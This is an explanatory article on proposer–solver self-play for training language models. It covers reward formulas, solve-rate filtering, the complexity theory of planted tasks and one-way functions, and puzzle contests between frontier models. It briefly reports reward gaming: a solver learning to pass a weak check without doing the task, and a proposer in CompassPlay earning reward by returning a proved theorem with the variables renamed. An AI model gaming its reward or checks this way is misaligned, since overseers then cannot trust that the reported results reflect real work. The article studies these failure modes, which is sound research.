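# Proposer–solver self-play and tasks harder than the proposer can solve

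## What proposer–solver self-play is, and what it means for a task to exceed the proposer

Proposer–solver self-play is a way of training AI models in which a proposer writes tasks and a solver tries to solve them. The two can be different models or copies of the same one. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, teacher, conjecturer or Alice, and the solver a reasoner, student, prover or Bob. The proposer earns reward when its tasks challenge the solver, and the solver earns reward for right answers. The designers hope that each will keep helping the other improve.

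The term "self-play" comes from board games, where programs learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. Researchers now use it more broadly, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, applies it to any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the asymmetric form, in which one side sets goals and the other tries to reach them, to experiments from 2017 and 2018 in simulated navigation and control.

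The idea has a new use in training language models, which outgrow the problem sets people write for them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the scarce resource as tasks that are valid, solvable and just difficult enough to train the current model. A model that wrote such tasks for itself would not need people to supply them, and Bailey and colleagues note that in principle its learning would have no limit. But if the tasks must keep getting harder, the proposer eventually has to write tasks it could not solve. It is not obvious how it would do that, or how anyone would know that the tasks were sound and their answers right.

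### One round of the loop

Details differ between systems, but *CompassPlay* (2026) and Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, describe much the same sequence:

1. The proposer receives a prompt, often with a few earlier tasks in it, and writes a candidate task.
2. A filter, the data gate, decides whether the task may enter the solver's training set. When the task is to predict what a Python program prints, the gate of Pu and colleagues runs the program twice and admits it only if it finishes without error and prints the same thing both times.
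3. The solver makes k separate attempts at the task, typically 8 or 16.
4. A check marks each attempt right or wrong. The share of right attempts is the solve rate, s.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, which means that it adjusts the models' weights to make the better-rewarded outputs more likely.

Ideally, the check is a procedure independent of both models, such as running a program or a proof checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls verification a fundamental challenge for this kind of training, because a solver trained against a weak check can learn to pass the check without doing the task, and the errors then carry into later rounds.

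The solver's reward is simple: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, give or take some partial credit. For the proposer, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a formula that has since become common:

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one right attempt and 0.125 for seven. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves, because the solver is assumed to learn little from such tasks.

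The proposer's reward has many variants. Bailey and colleagues also withhold reward for the easiest 30% of each batch. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, reward the proposer for the structure of its problems, then use the solve rate to choose which problems to keep. The exact form of the reward may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changed the Absolute Zero formula to aim at a 50% solve rate, and accuracy fell slightly, though it tested only two fairly small models.

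### What a failed attempt can mean

That formula does not include the proposer's own ability. A solver can fail a task eight times out of eight in four quite different situations, and papers often call them all "hard" without distinguishing them.

A task can be beyond the solver but well within the proposer's reach if the proposer is the better problem-solver, like a teacher setting algebra for a class. To check whether a task exceeds the proposer, one can ask the proposer to solve it from the statement alone, without the notes or answer it used to write the task. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) applied this test after a contest in which 18 language models set each other programming puzzles. The models solved 90.0% of their own valid puzzles, so most of these puzzles did not exceed their proposers.

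The proposer may also hold an answer that it could not have found. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97, get 8,633, and ask a friend for the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy, but finding the factors from the product alone is very hard, even for the person who posed the question. This is a planted task, which is built backwards from an answer that the proposer picked first. Complexity theory studies the operations that allow it as one-way functions. About a tenth of the valid puzzles in Henniger and Poesia's contest may have been too hard for their own proposers, who supplied a correct answer but then failed to find one from scratch. For about 5%, the opponent failed as well. However, one failed retry is weak evidence that a proposer can't solve its puzzle.

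In other cases, neither model has an answer, but a checker would recognise one. Henniger and Poesia give the example of a program, only a few lines long, that tests whether a list of numbers forms a new cycle in the Collatz sequence (halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one). They describe finding a list that passes the test as an open problem in mathematics. The proposer in Bailey and colleagues' system routinely states theorems without having a proof of them. It writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

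Finally, it may be that neither model has an answer and there is no way to recognise one. Self-play then cannot distinguish a deep question from a meaningless one. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing and scientific hypotheses as examples, and argues that difficulty is ill-defined in such domains because there is no success rate to measure it by.

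A task exceeds its proposer only if the proposer cannot solve it from the problem statement alone. This excludes the teacher who sets an algebra problem she can solve herself. Among the remaining tasks, those whose answer the proposer already has are the most useful for training, because there is an answer to check the solver's against and the solver has some chance of getting it right. A theorem that nobody can yet prove yields no reward until somebody proves it.

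The comparison to a teacher needs care when both roles share one set of weights. Zhao and colleagues, Pu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues each train a single model and switch its role by changing the prompt, so neither role is stronger. If the model gets a task right as proposer and wrong as solver, the gap comes from information in its prompt or notes, a larger budget of time or tools, or luck in sampling. Without these advantages, the proposer cannot solve any task that the solver cannot. What looks like a teacher's question is therefore a task whose answer the model has but could not have found without them. Bailey and colleagues keep separate weights but start both roles from the same model, so any difference in ability has to develop during training.

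Jiang and colleagues' system shows how hard such gaps are to interpret. Its proposer writes a planning problem that a factory or delivery firm might face, in three forms: a story in plain words, a mathematical formulation, and code. Conventional optimisation software solves the formulation to get the right answer. The solver receives only the story. Over 15 rounds, it made eight attempts at each problem the software had solved. It failed every attempt on 55.7% of these problems, got one to six right on 32.3%, and got seven or eight right on the other 12.0%.

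Some of that 55.7% are probably tasks the proposer cannot solve either, since it shares weights with the solver. Others may be unsolvable because the story leaves out a constraint, an error the software cannot catch because it checks only the formulation. Jiang and colleagues instruct the proposer to keep the story and formulation consistent, and they rely on the solver's occasional successes to filter out mismatches. That filter provides little evidence about problems the solver never solved.

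### Which tasks a solve-rate filter admits

Jiang and colleagues discard those problems anyway before the solver trains on them, keeping only tasks with mixed results. Many systems without an explicit rule do the same in effect, because GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

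Let p be the true probability that one attempt succeeds. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out, k independent attempts all come out the same with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ. A task therefore passes the filter with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ.

For p = 0.01 and k = 8, (1 − p)ᵏ is about 0.923 and pᵏ is negligible, which leaves about 7.7%. The proposer's average reward under the common formula is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ, because the average of 1 − s is 1 − p, and giving no reward for total failure subtracts (1 − p)ᵏ.

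| True success probability p | Chance of passing, k = 8 | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 0.287 |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.496 |
| 0.8 | 83.2% | 0.200 |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same calculation to identify p from 0.2 to 0.8 as the range in which a group of eight is reliably informative. One success in eight earns the highest reward on a single task, but the average reward peaks at a p of about 0.26, so over many tasks a proposer does best by writing ones that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. This agrees well with the band of one to three successes in eight that Wolf and colleagues count as useful. Before any training, only 5.3% to 10.1% of their proposer's code tasks fell in that band, depending on the solver.

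More attempts would let in harder tasks but require more computation. For p = 0.01, *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a group needs 100 attempts on average to include both right and wrong answers, and 229 for a 90% chance of including both. A score of zero doesn't prove that the solver can't solve a task. *REIN* (2026) notes that a run of failures only puts an upper limit on p, and after eight failures that limit is still as high as about 31% at 95% confidence.

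A task with p = 0 never passes the filter, however large k is. Any task that passes is therefore one the current solver sometimes gets right, and if the proposer and solver share weights, the proposer also sometimes gets it right when given only the task statement. Within a single round, then, "harder than the proposer can solve" can only mean "harder than the proposer usually solves".

Any larger growth in difficulty has to come from repeated rounds. A task that the solver gets right once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of passing. If training on easier related tasks raises the solver's success rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to about a third, and the solver can start to learn from the task. Tasks pitched at the weaker solver of earlier rounds also become too easy, as Yu and colleagues observe, so the proposer has to keep raising the difficulty. Whether the solver improves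 this way, and for how long, is an empirical question. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* argues that self-play is limited by the reasoning capacity of the model it starts from, and Bailey and colleagues report that existing methods level off in long runs, which they attribute to the tasks.

### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring an attempt usually takes a reference answer, and a proposer can come by one in five ways:

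- It can build the task from the answer, as with the two primes.
- It can do the task first, which is how Alice sets challenges for Bob in simulated worlds.
- It can write a program and let a computer run it, as in Absolute Zero, so that the output becomes the answer.
- It can read a source that the solver cannot see and ask about its contents.
- It can take a vote among the solver's attempts and treat the most frequent answer, the majority label, as correct, as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) does for arithmetic, where checking a sum is about as hard as computing it.

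Planting an answer or running a program can give the proposer a correct answer that it could not have reached by its own reasoning. A vote labels the task with the solver's most common answer, so the label is wrong whenever that answer is wrong.

### Invalid and degenerate tasks

One of the two kinds of bad task that recur in the literature is the invalid task, which is ill-posed, has no answer, or comes with a wrong reference answer. In one round of Henniger and Poesia's contest, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated a task to find a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. Its own solution, 123,456, was wrong. The referee program detected the mistake at once because the rules required every proposer to submit an answer for testing.

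A degenerate task is valid but earns its reward without testing any useful ability, for instance through its size, a formatting trap or repetition of one template. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and learned to return it with the variables renamed. Lean can check a proof of the renamed theorem, but writing that proof doesn't improve the solver.

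The usual difficulty reward does not reflect either fault, since it depends only on the solve rate. If a task has a wrong reference answer and the solver makes the same mistake once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a sound task that the solver gets right half the time.

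## Complexity theory: when problems can be written together with their answers

If a proposer builds a task backwards from an answer, the task is guaranteed to have an answer. In the 1980s, complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, began studying whether such tasks can also be hard. Their answer depends on an unproven assumption.

### The Challenger–Solver game

In *The Challenger-Solver game*, Gurevich (1989) imagined a Challenger who repeatedly picks instances of a problem and a Solver who tries to solve them. The problems come from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Checking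 a proposed set of values is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ sets to try.

P is the class of problems that can be solved efficiently, and most researchers believe that it is smaller than NP. Gurevich pointed out that even if P and NP differ, so that hard instances exist, the Challenger might need exponential time to find them. Some problems that are hard in the worst case are very easy on typical instances. An example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. On random networks, a simple search settles this in 197 steps on average, whatever the size of the network, because large random networks contain many groups of four points that all link to one another, and one such group rules out a three-colouring.

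The Challenger therefore needs a problem that is hard on average, with an efficient way to draw instances that are usually hard. Gurevich's definition compares the two players' work. Suppose the Challenger draws random bit strings and the Solver needs 4ⁱ steps for a string starting with i zeros. The Challenger needs about 1,000 draws to get a string with ten leading zeros, and the Solver then needs about a million steps to solve it. The Solver's work is only the square of the Challenger's, so this problem counts as easy.

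*Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) describes a version of the game in which the Solver wins by finding a solution, or by default if the instance has none. If the Solver finds nothing, there may be no efficient way to tell whether the instance was hard or impossible, and therefore who won. A self-play system faces the same uncertainty when all eight attempts at a task fail.

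### Professor Grouse's revenge

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) tells the game as a story. In a famous anecdote, a teacher asks a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss finds the sum at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting him problems he cannot solve. Grouse has to present the answer to the class afterwards, so he can only set problems whose answers are easy to check. How well he does depends on which of five possible worlds he lives in.

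In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something close to that is true. Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one, so Grouse has no chance of stumping him.

In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but every NP problem is easy on average under any distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Grouse can stump Gauss only by working hard himself. He might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss cannot solve in a month. Impagliazzo noticed that the solution to one problem often suggests the next, which matters for training in rounds. Suppose a problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up. If the first takes one hour to think up and two to solve, the second takes those three hours to think up and another six to solve, and the third takes eighteen to solve. The solving time triples at each step, so after a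 few more steps the problems take too long to solve.

Pessiland is the world that Impagliazzo considered the worst. In it, Grouse can easily produce problems that are hard on average, but he cannot produce them together with their answers. He can stump Gauss, but he cannot fully humiliate him, because he cannot solve the problems either.

Grouse succeeds in the remaining two worlds, which Impagliazzo called Minicrypt and Cryptomania, because both contain one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. These let him pose hard problems whose answers he already has. Cryptomania also allows public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line. There, Grouse and a favourite student could talk openly in class and settle on a problem that both can answer but Gauss cannot.

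Nobody knows which world is ours. The blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) reported that most computer scientists would pick Cryptomania or Minicrypt. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof, found by an AI model, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis, which Impagliazzo proposed with Ramamohan Paturi, held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm, which comes with a proof checked in Lean, is faster than that. It is still not polynomial, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* noted, so it does not show that we live in Algorithmica.

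Heuristica is also hard to rule out. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems built on NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, the best known theorem gives worst-case algorithms that run in time 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n, which is far from polynomial.

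### Why hard planted tasks and one-way functions are the same thing

A function f is one-way if it meets two conditions. There is an efficient way to compute f(r) from r. And for every efficient algorithm A, which may use randomness, the chance of reversing f on a random r of n bits is negligible:

Pr[ f(A(f(r))) = f(r) ] ≤ μ(n),

where μ(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n. The algorithm need not find the original r. Any input that produces the same output counts as a success.

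Gurevich credits Impagliazzo with observing that such functions exist if and only if someone can efficiently produce hard problems together with their solutions. The proof is short in both directions.

Suppose first that f is one-way. The challenger picks a random r, computes x = f(r), and poses the problem "find an input that f maps to x". The challenger already has a solution, r, and anyone can check a proposed solution by applying f once. An efficient solver that often succeeded would be able to reverse f, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

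Suppose the challenger has an efficient program S that turns random bits r into a pair (x, w), where x is a problem and w is a solution to it. Suppose also that no efficient solver can find solutions to these problems with more than negligible probability. Let f(r) be the problem x without w. This function is easy to compute because it only requires running S.

If an efficient algorithm A could reverse f, a solver who receives x could run A to get some bits r′ that also produce x, then run S on r′ to get a pair (x, w′). The solution w′ would be correct, though it might differ from the challenger's w. The solver would have efficiently solved a problem assumed to be hard, so no such A can exist, and f is one-way.

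This second argument applies to problems of any form, whether equations, programs or stories about delivery firms. If a sampler reliably plants answers in problems that are hard for every efficient solver, it contains a one-way function. In Pessiland, any such sampler fails, because a solver can recover the bits that generated the problem and read off the answer.

Researchers have also found natural problems whose difficulty is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when it is mildly hard on average to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit.

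### Multiplication as a toy one-way function

Multiplying 1009 by 1013 takes one step and gives 1,022,117. Someone who has only the product can look for the factors by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Both factors are prime, so the first division that leaves no remainder is the 169th, by 1009.

The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes 10,000 products of single digits, which a computer does in an instant. Factoring the result by trial division would mean testing more than 10⁹⁶ primes. Much better methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Impagliazzo cautioned that there is no theoretical reason why factoring should be hard, and that confidence in its difficulty comes from decades of failure to find a good method. He also noted that a quantum computer could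 factor large numbers efficiently.

The same product, 1,022,117, is the divisor in DeepSeek-V3.2's faulty puzzle about fifth powers. To make the puzzle sound with 123,456 as its answer, the model only had to raise 123,456 to the fifth power, divide by 1,022,117, and use the remainder, 995,348, as the target. Even the faulty version has exactly one solution below 1,022,117. It is 394,033, which is easy to calculate for anyone who knows the factors 1009 and 1013.

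The theory assumes that the challenger computes f without mistakes. A language model that computes f without running a program can make a mistake, and the planted task then has a wrong reference answer. A proposer can avoid this by running a program to compute f.

### Planting can give the answer away

A task with a correctly planted solution can still be easy. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues studied this for 3-SAT in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three terms, at least one of which must be true. Each term is a variable or its negation. The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose values for all the variables, then add random clauses that those values satisfy.

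Suppose the planted solution sets every variable to true. Three variables can form eight clauses, depending on which are negated, and the planted solution satisfies all except the one with three negations. Variables appear 21 times in the other seven clauses, 12 times plain and 9 times negated, so each variable appears in the form that matches the solution about 57% of the time. A solver can follow this bias towards the solution without being told about the bias.

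Barthel and colleagues found that a standard local search, which changes one variable at a time, solved such formulas easily. Its running time grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 1.58, and it could handle formulas with about 10,000 variables. They then adjusted the mix of clauses so that each variable and its negation appeared equally often. Formulas from one such mix were still fairly easy to solve, but for a range of others the search time grew exponentially.

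At the edge of that range, local search also took exponential time, but the formulas had a hidden structure that let a solver rewrite them as linear equations and solve them in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. A proposer that tested these tasks only against local search would have judged them very hard. Calling a planted task hard is a claim about the best available method, so a solver's failures with other methods aren't enough to establish it.

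### Guaranteed answers that nobody knows

Besides planting a solution, one can be certain that a problem has one by choosing a kind of problem in which every instance does. For example, any ten whole numbers from 1 to 99 form 1,023 non-empty groups, and no group adds up to more than 990, so at least two groups must have the same total. Whoever wrote the list can be sure of this without knowing which groups they are. The same argument works for any hundred numbers of up to 28 digits, which form more than 10³⁰ groups, all with totals below 10³⁰.

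Complexity theorists call the class of such search problems TFNP. One of the best known is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof does not give a quick way to find one.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, published in 2020, showed that a challenger who can produce hard problems at all can also produce hard problems that are certain to have solutions. Informally, their theorem is that if NP is hard on average, then at least one of two things holds:

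- One-way functions exist, and the challenger can plant answers.
- TFNP contains problems that are hard on average, and the challenger can draw instances that are guaranteed to have an answer without knowing what it is.

The proof starts with a challenger who draws a large batch of random instances and asks for solutions to at least a third of them. Such a batch is almost certainly solvable, even if the challenger cannot solve any of it. A known technique removes the remaining doubt but adds a round of messages between the players. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam then showed that a standard method for removing that round keeps the puzzle hard unless one-way functions exist, in which case the challenger can choose an answer first and build the problem around it. The theorem has a small gap because it assumes a problem that is hard at all large sizes, but the resulting problem may be hard only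 at infinitely many sizes.

In Pessiland, Grouse still cannot show the class an answer, but he can now prove that one exists, so Gauss cannot excuse his failure by calling the problem impossible. The equivalent for a proposer would be a source of hard tasks that always have solutions, which would improve on conjectures, since those may be false or unprovable. However, the tasks would come without reference answers, so the system would need a checker that can recognise a solution. The theorem also does not show which of the two possibilities holds or provide a practical set of problems.

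### A proposer that knows its opponent

The results so far concern problems that are hard for every efficient solver. A proposer in self-play has the advantage of facing only one solver, and it may have detailed information about that solver. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) proved in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* that if P and NP differ, then for any efficient SAT-solving program, an efficient procedure can find satisfiable formulas on which the program fails, along with their solutions. The procedure works for infinitely many formula sizes and does not need one-way functions.

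The procedure makes the solver search for its own failures. It writes a formula that encodes the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of size n that this solver cannot solve", and gives it to the solver. If the solver finds a solution, that solution contains a formula the solver fails on and the values that satisfy that formula. If the solver fails although a solution exists, the formula it was given is itself a satisfiable formula that it cannot solve. Bogdanov and colleagues designed the encoding so that the procedure can then assemble a solution from smaller failures.

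These tasks are hard in a weaker sense than those built on one-way functions, because the procedure takes longer to run than the solver does, and a solver with more time might succeed. In the paper's terms, Grouse (the proposer) is willing to spend longer finding a problem than Gauss (the solver) will spend solving it. An earlier theorem by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, is limited in a similar way. It shows that every efficient algorithm has some source of problems on which it often errs, but not that any one source is hard for all algorithms. The proposer would therefore have to start again with the improved solver after each round of training.

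### From efficient algorithms to trained models

All of these theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they do not determine whether a particular model can factor a particular 12-digit number. Impagliazzo openly set aside questions of this kind, such as whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useful. He also assumed that if an efficient algorithm exists, everyone in that world knows it.

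A trained model may well not know the right method, which makes a proposer's job much easier than Grouse's. The proposer can plant tasks that are hard for its solver, even in Algorithmica, until the solver learns that method. It can also use small advantages. In Gurevich's example with the leading zeros, the Challenger makes a thousand draws and the Solver needs a million steps. That difference is negligible in the theory, but it may be too large for a solver with a fixed amount of computation.

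In another respect the proposer has a harder job than Grouse, because the theory assumes that r is random and secret. If a language model makes up r itself, it may favour some values, and a solver with the same weights may favour the same ones. DeepSeek-V3.2's puzzle, for example, uses 123,456, which an opponent might well try early. Drawing r from a random-number generator would remove this weakness.

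The larger problem is that the theory deals only with whether tasks are hard, while self-play needs tasks that teach the solver something. A solver can fail two tasks equally often for different reasons. A solver that cannot factor the product of two 100-digit primes is missing information, and the proposer, which has no better method, would also fail without its record of the primes. A solver may instead lack a skill that it could learn. For example, a proposer can differentiate x² sin x by a mechanical rule to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, then ask for a function with this derivative. The solver may fail at first, but it could learn integration by parts, which solves this problem and many others like it.

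One-way functions are the extreme case of missing information. If f is one-way, then by definition a solver can't learn an efficient way to reverse it. Its success probability on large instances stays close to zero however long it trains, so every attempt fails and a solve-rate filter discards the task. The same is true of the hash and cipher puzzles that language models sometimes write for each other, when they are large enough. A solver can do small ones by trying every possibility, but this gives it practice in repetition and arithmetic more than insight.

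Planted tasks are therefore useful for training when there is an efficient way to solve them that the solver has not learned yet. The existence of such a method would make the same tasks useless in cryptography. A solve rate of zero can't identify these tasks, and neither can the proposer's failure to solve them from scratch, because tasks that merely hide information produce the same results. A better test would be to train the solver on some solved examples from the same source and then give it new ones. If it improves on the new examples, it was missing a skill. If it does not, the tasks may hide information, or the solver could need more examples or a better way of learning from them.

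## Puzzle contests between frontier models: writing measured against solving

Contests between existing models measure how often a model writes a sound puzzle, how often another model fails to solve it, and sometimes whether the proposer could have solved it. The puzzles have a fixed size, and no theorem establishes how hard they are. The organisers do not train the models between rounds, so a contest cannot show whether a self-play loop would improve or go wrong over time.

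### How the duels work

Henniger and Poesia took the idea for their contest from sixteenth-century mathematicians, who fought duels by setting each other problems. Their revised study, from October 2026, covers 918 duels between 18 models, six for each pair. Each puzzle is a short Python function that takes a number or a piece of text and returns true or false. The solver has to find an input for which it returns true.

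In each round, the proposer receives the rules, the earlier puzzles from the duel and an instruction to make the new puzzle as hard as it can. It writes the function, then a sample answer that the solver never sees. The models do this without running code. A referee program then runs the function on the sample answer, and if the result is not true, the proposer forfeits the round. If the sample answer works, the round is a draw if the solver also finds a working answer, and the proposer wins if the solver doesn't.

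The sample answer failed in 28.2% of proposals, and the opponent solved another 55.6%, so proposers won about 16% of rounds. Good solvers tended to be good proposers (correlation 0.81). This is partly due to the rules, since a model that cannot run its own puzzle must work out unaided whether the sample answer fits, and so needs to calculate accurately in both roles.

An earlier version of the study, with ten models, tracked the puzzles over the ten rounds of each duel. Henniger and Poesia later gave all the valid puzzles to GPT-5 mini, which solved 86.8% of those from first rounds and 77.4% of those from tenth rounds, so the proposers had made their puzzles harder. But the share of sample answers that failed also rose, from 24.4% to 41.1%, and proposers won no more often, taking 12 of the 90 first rounds and 9 of the 90 tenth rounds.

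### Can proposers solve their own puzzles?

After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles to solve from scratch. This was the contests' most direct test of whether proposers write tasks they cannot solve. Overall, the models solved 90.0% of their own puzzles, but GPT-5.4 solved only 82.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 77.4%. For 95.0% of the puzzles, the proposer or its opponent in the duel found a solution.

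Together with the results of the duels, these totals are enough to divide the valid puzzles into four groups:

| Share of valid puzzles | Opponent solved it | Opponent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer solved it cold | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| Proposer failed it cold | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Opponents failed 22.6% of the valid puzzles, and the proposers could solve more than three-quarters of those themselves. So when a proposer won a round, it had usually written a puzzle that it was better at solving than its opponent was. Only the bottom row contains puzzles that may be too hard for their proposer to solve.

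The strength of those candidates depends on how many tries the proposers had. Henniger and Poesia give no number, but their totals are consistent with one try per puzzle. At 95% confidence, a single failure is compatible with a success probability as high as 95%. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of its own puzzles would fail about a tenth of them on a single try, even though none were beyond it.

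Chance is probably not the whole explanation. Opponents solved about 80% of the puzzles the proposer solved cold but only half of those it failed, so it tended to fail on the harder ones. But the proposer could still solve a harder-than-average puzzle on most tries.

Some failures may have had nothing to do with the mathematics. In one duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a very short Python expression whose value is its own text. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same expression as Gemini's own solution but lost the round because it put the expression between backticks, the marks that set off code in a chat reply. The same mistake would count as a failure when a model attempts its own puzzle.

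The two models with notably low scores also differ in a way that the overall rates don't show. GPT-5.4 failed 115 of its own puzzles, and its opponents solved only 16 of them. The other 99 make up about a fifth of all the puzzles that neither side solved, though GPT-5.4 was only one of 18 models in the contest. DeepSeek-V3.2's opponents solved 50 of the puzzles that it failed, so it may have lacked a skill that training could supply. GPT-5.4's 99 puzzles could be deep, or they could just contain a well-hidden number. To solve one of its winning puzzles, which was six lines of code, the opponent had to find a divisor of a large number, and the intended divisor was the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1.

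Repeated cold attempts, with as much time as the proposer had to write the puzzle, would separate bad luck from inability. The result would still depend on the contest's rules, because a proposer that forfeits whenever its sample answer fails has a reason to stick to puzzles it is sure about. The 10% failure rate therefore measures what models write under that penalty. They might write more puzzles they can't solve themselves if they could run code to check the answers.

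### What the referee catches and what it misses

DeepSeek-V3.2's faulty puzzle about fifth powers is a small version of RSA, an encryption method that raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a product of two primes. Someone who knows the primes, here 1009 and 1013, can reverse this. The solver multiplies 1008 by 1012 to get 1,020,096, then finds the smallest multiple of 5 that is one more than a multiple of 1,020,096. This is 4,080,385, or 5 times 816,077. Raising the target, 754,241, to the power 816,077 and taking the remainder as before gives the solution, 394,033.

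DeepSeek-V3.2 did not need to do this arithmetic itself, because the referee accepts an answer written as an expression. It could have submitted `pow(754241, 816077, 1022117)`. In another duel, Claude Opus 4.8 gave its sample answer as a line of Python that builds up a large number step by step, and the referee computed the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost a round on a sound puzzle. The task was to find whole numbers u and v with u² − 61v² = 1 and v above 10¹⁷, a version of a challenge Pierre de Fermat set in 1657. The smallest positive solution is u = 1,766,319,049 and v = 226,153,980, and a standard formula gives the next one, which is large enough. Only the first five digits of Gemini's value for u matched the correct value, 6,239,765,965,720,528,801. Henniger and Poesia attribute the error to a multiplication mistake, because the model had recalled the theory correctly.

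Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that had no answer. Its function returns true if `x == 0 and 1 / x < 0`, and false if an error occurs. The intended answer was −0.0, a negative zero that computers can store. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, 1 divided by −0.0 is minus infinity, but Python treats any division by zero as an error, so the function always returns false.

The referee scored all three puzzles the same way. The 28.2% failure rate for sample answers therefore covers both impossible puzzles and sound ones whose proposers made a mistake, so it overstates how often the models wrote impossible puzzles. The rule is still sensible for training, because a wrong reference answer does harm even when the question is good. But it also discards every sound puzzle for which the proposer has no correct answer, and these are among the most likely to be too hard for the proposer.

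A working sample answer does not show that a puzzle is hard. One DeepSeek-V3.2 puzzle required a number that RSA encryption leaves unchanged. The intended method combines remainders. With the small primes above, for example, 766,841 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 1009 and remainder 0 when divided by 1013. Any power of it leaves the same two remainders, so encryption does not change it. Finding such a number normally requires the factors. DeepSeek-V3.2's sample answer, 233,341,700,023, was correct. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which encryption also leaves unchanged because 1 to any power is 1.

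The referee could not reject the puzzle, because it was valid and both answers worked. A self-play loop would deal with this mistake by itself, since solvers would soon find the shortcut and the proposer would earn little reward. A puzzle that solvers fail for a poor reason is a bigger problem, because it keeps earning reward.

Gemini 3 Flash set a puzzle that depended on Python trivia. The solver had to find a negative whole number whose hash, an integer that Python computes from the number, is twice the number itself. A small number's hash is normally the number itself, but Python's standard implementation reserves the hash −1 to signal an error and gives the number −1 the hash −2, so −1 is the only answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this fact to solve the puzzle. A model without this knowledge could hardly work it out from the puzzle's code, so a failure would show a gap in knowledge about Python.

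### Why strong proposers favour hashing and cryptography

Python's `hash` has little in common with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-digit code that nobody knows how to reverse. Because cryptographic hashes are thought to be one-way, they are useful to a proposer building a puzzle around an answer it has already chosen. But a model that cannot run code has to compute the hash itself, and it loses the round if it gets one digit wrong.

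This favours strong models. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-5.2, without extended thinking, built a puzzle around the SHA-256 hash of the phrase "hard-to-guess-42" but made up the hash's digits. It forfeited 97.8% of its rounds as proposer. GPT-5.2 Pro forfeited 14.4%, and its opponents failed to solve about half of its valid puzzles. Strong models also make mistakes. In the revised study, GPT-5.5 wrote an otherwise sound puzzle about elliptic curves but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it recalled from memory.

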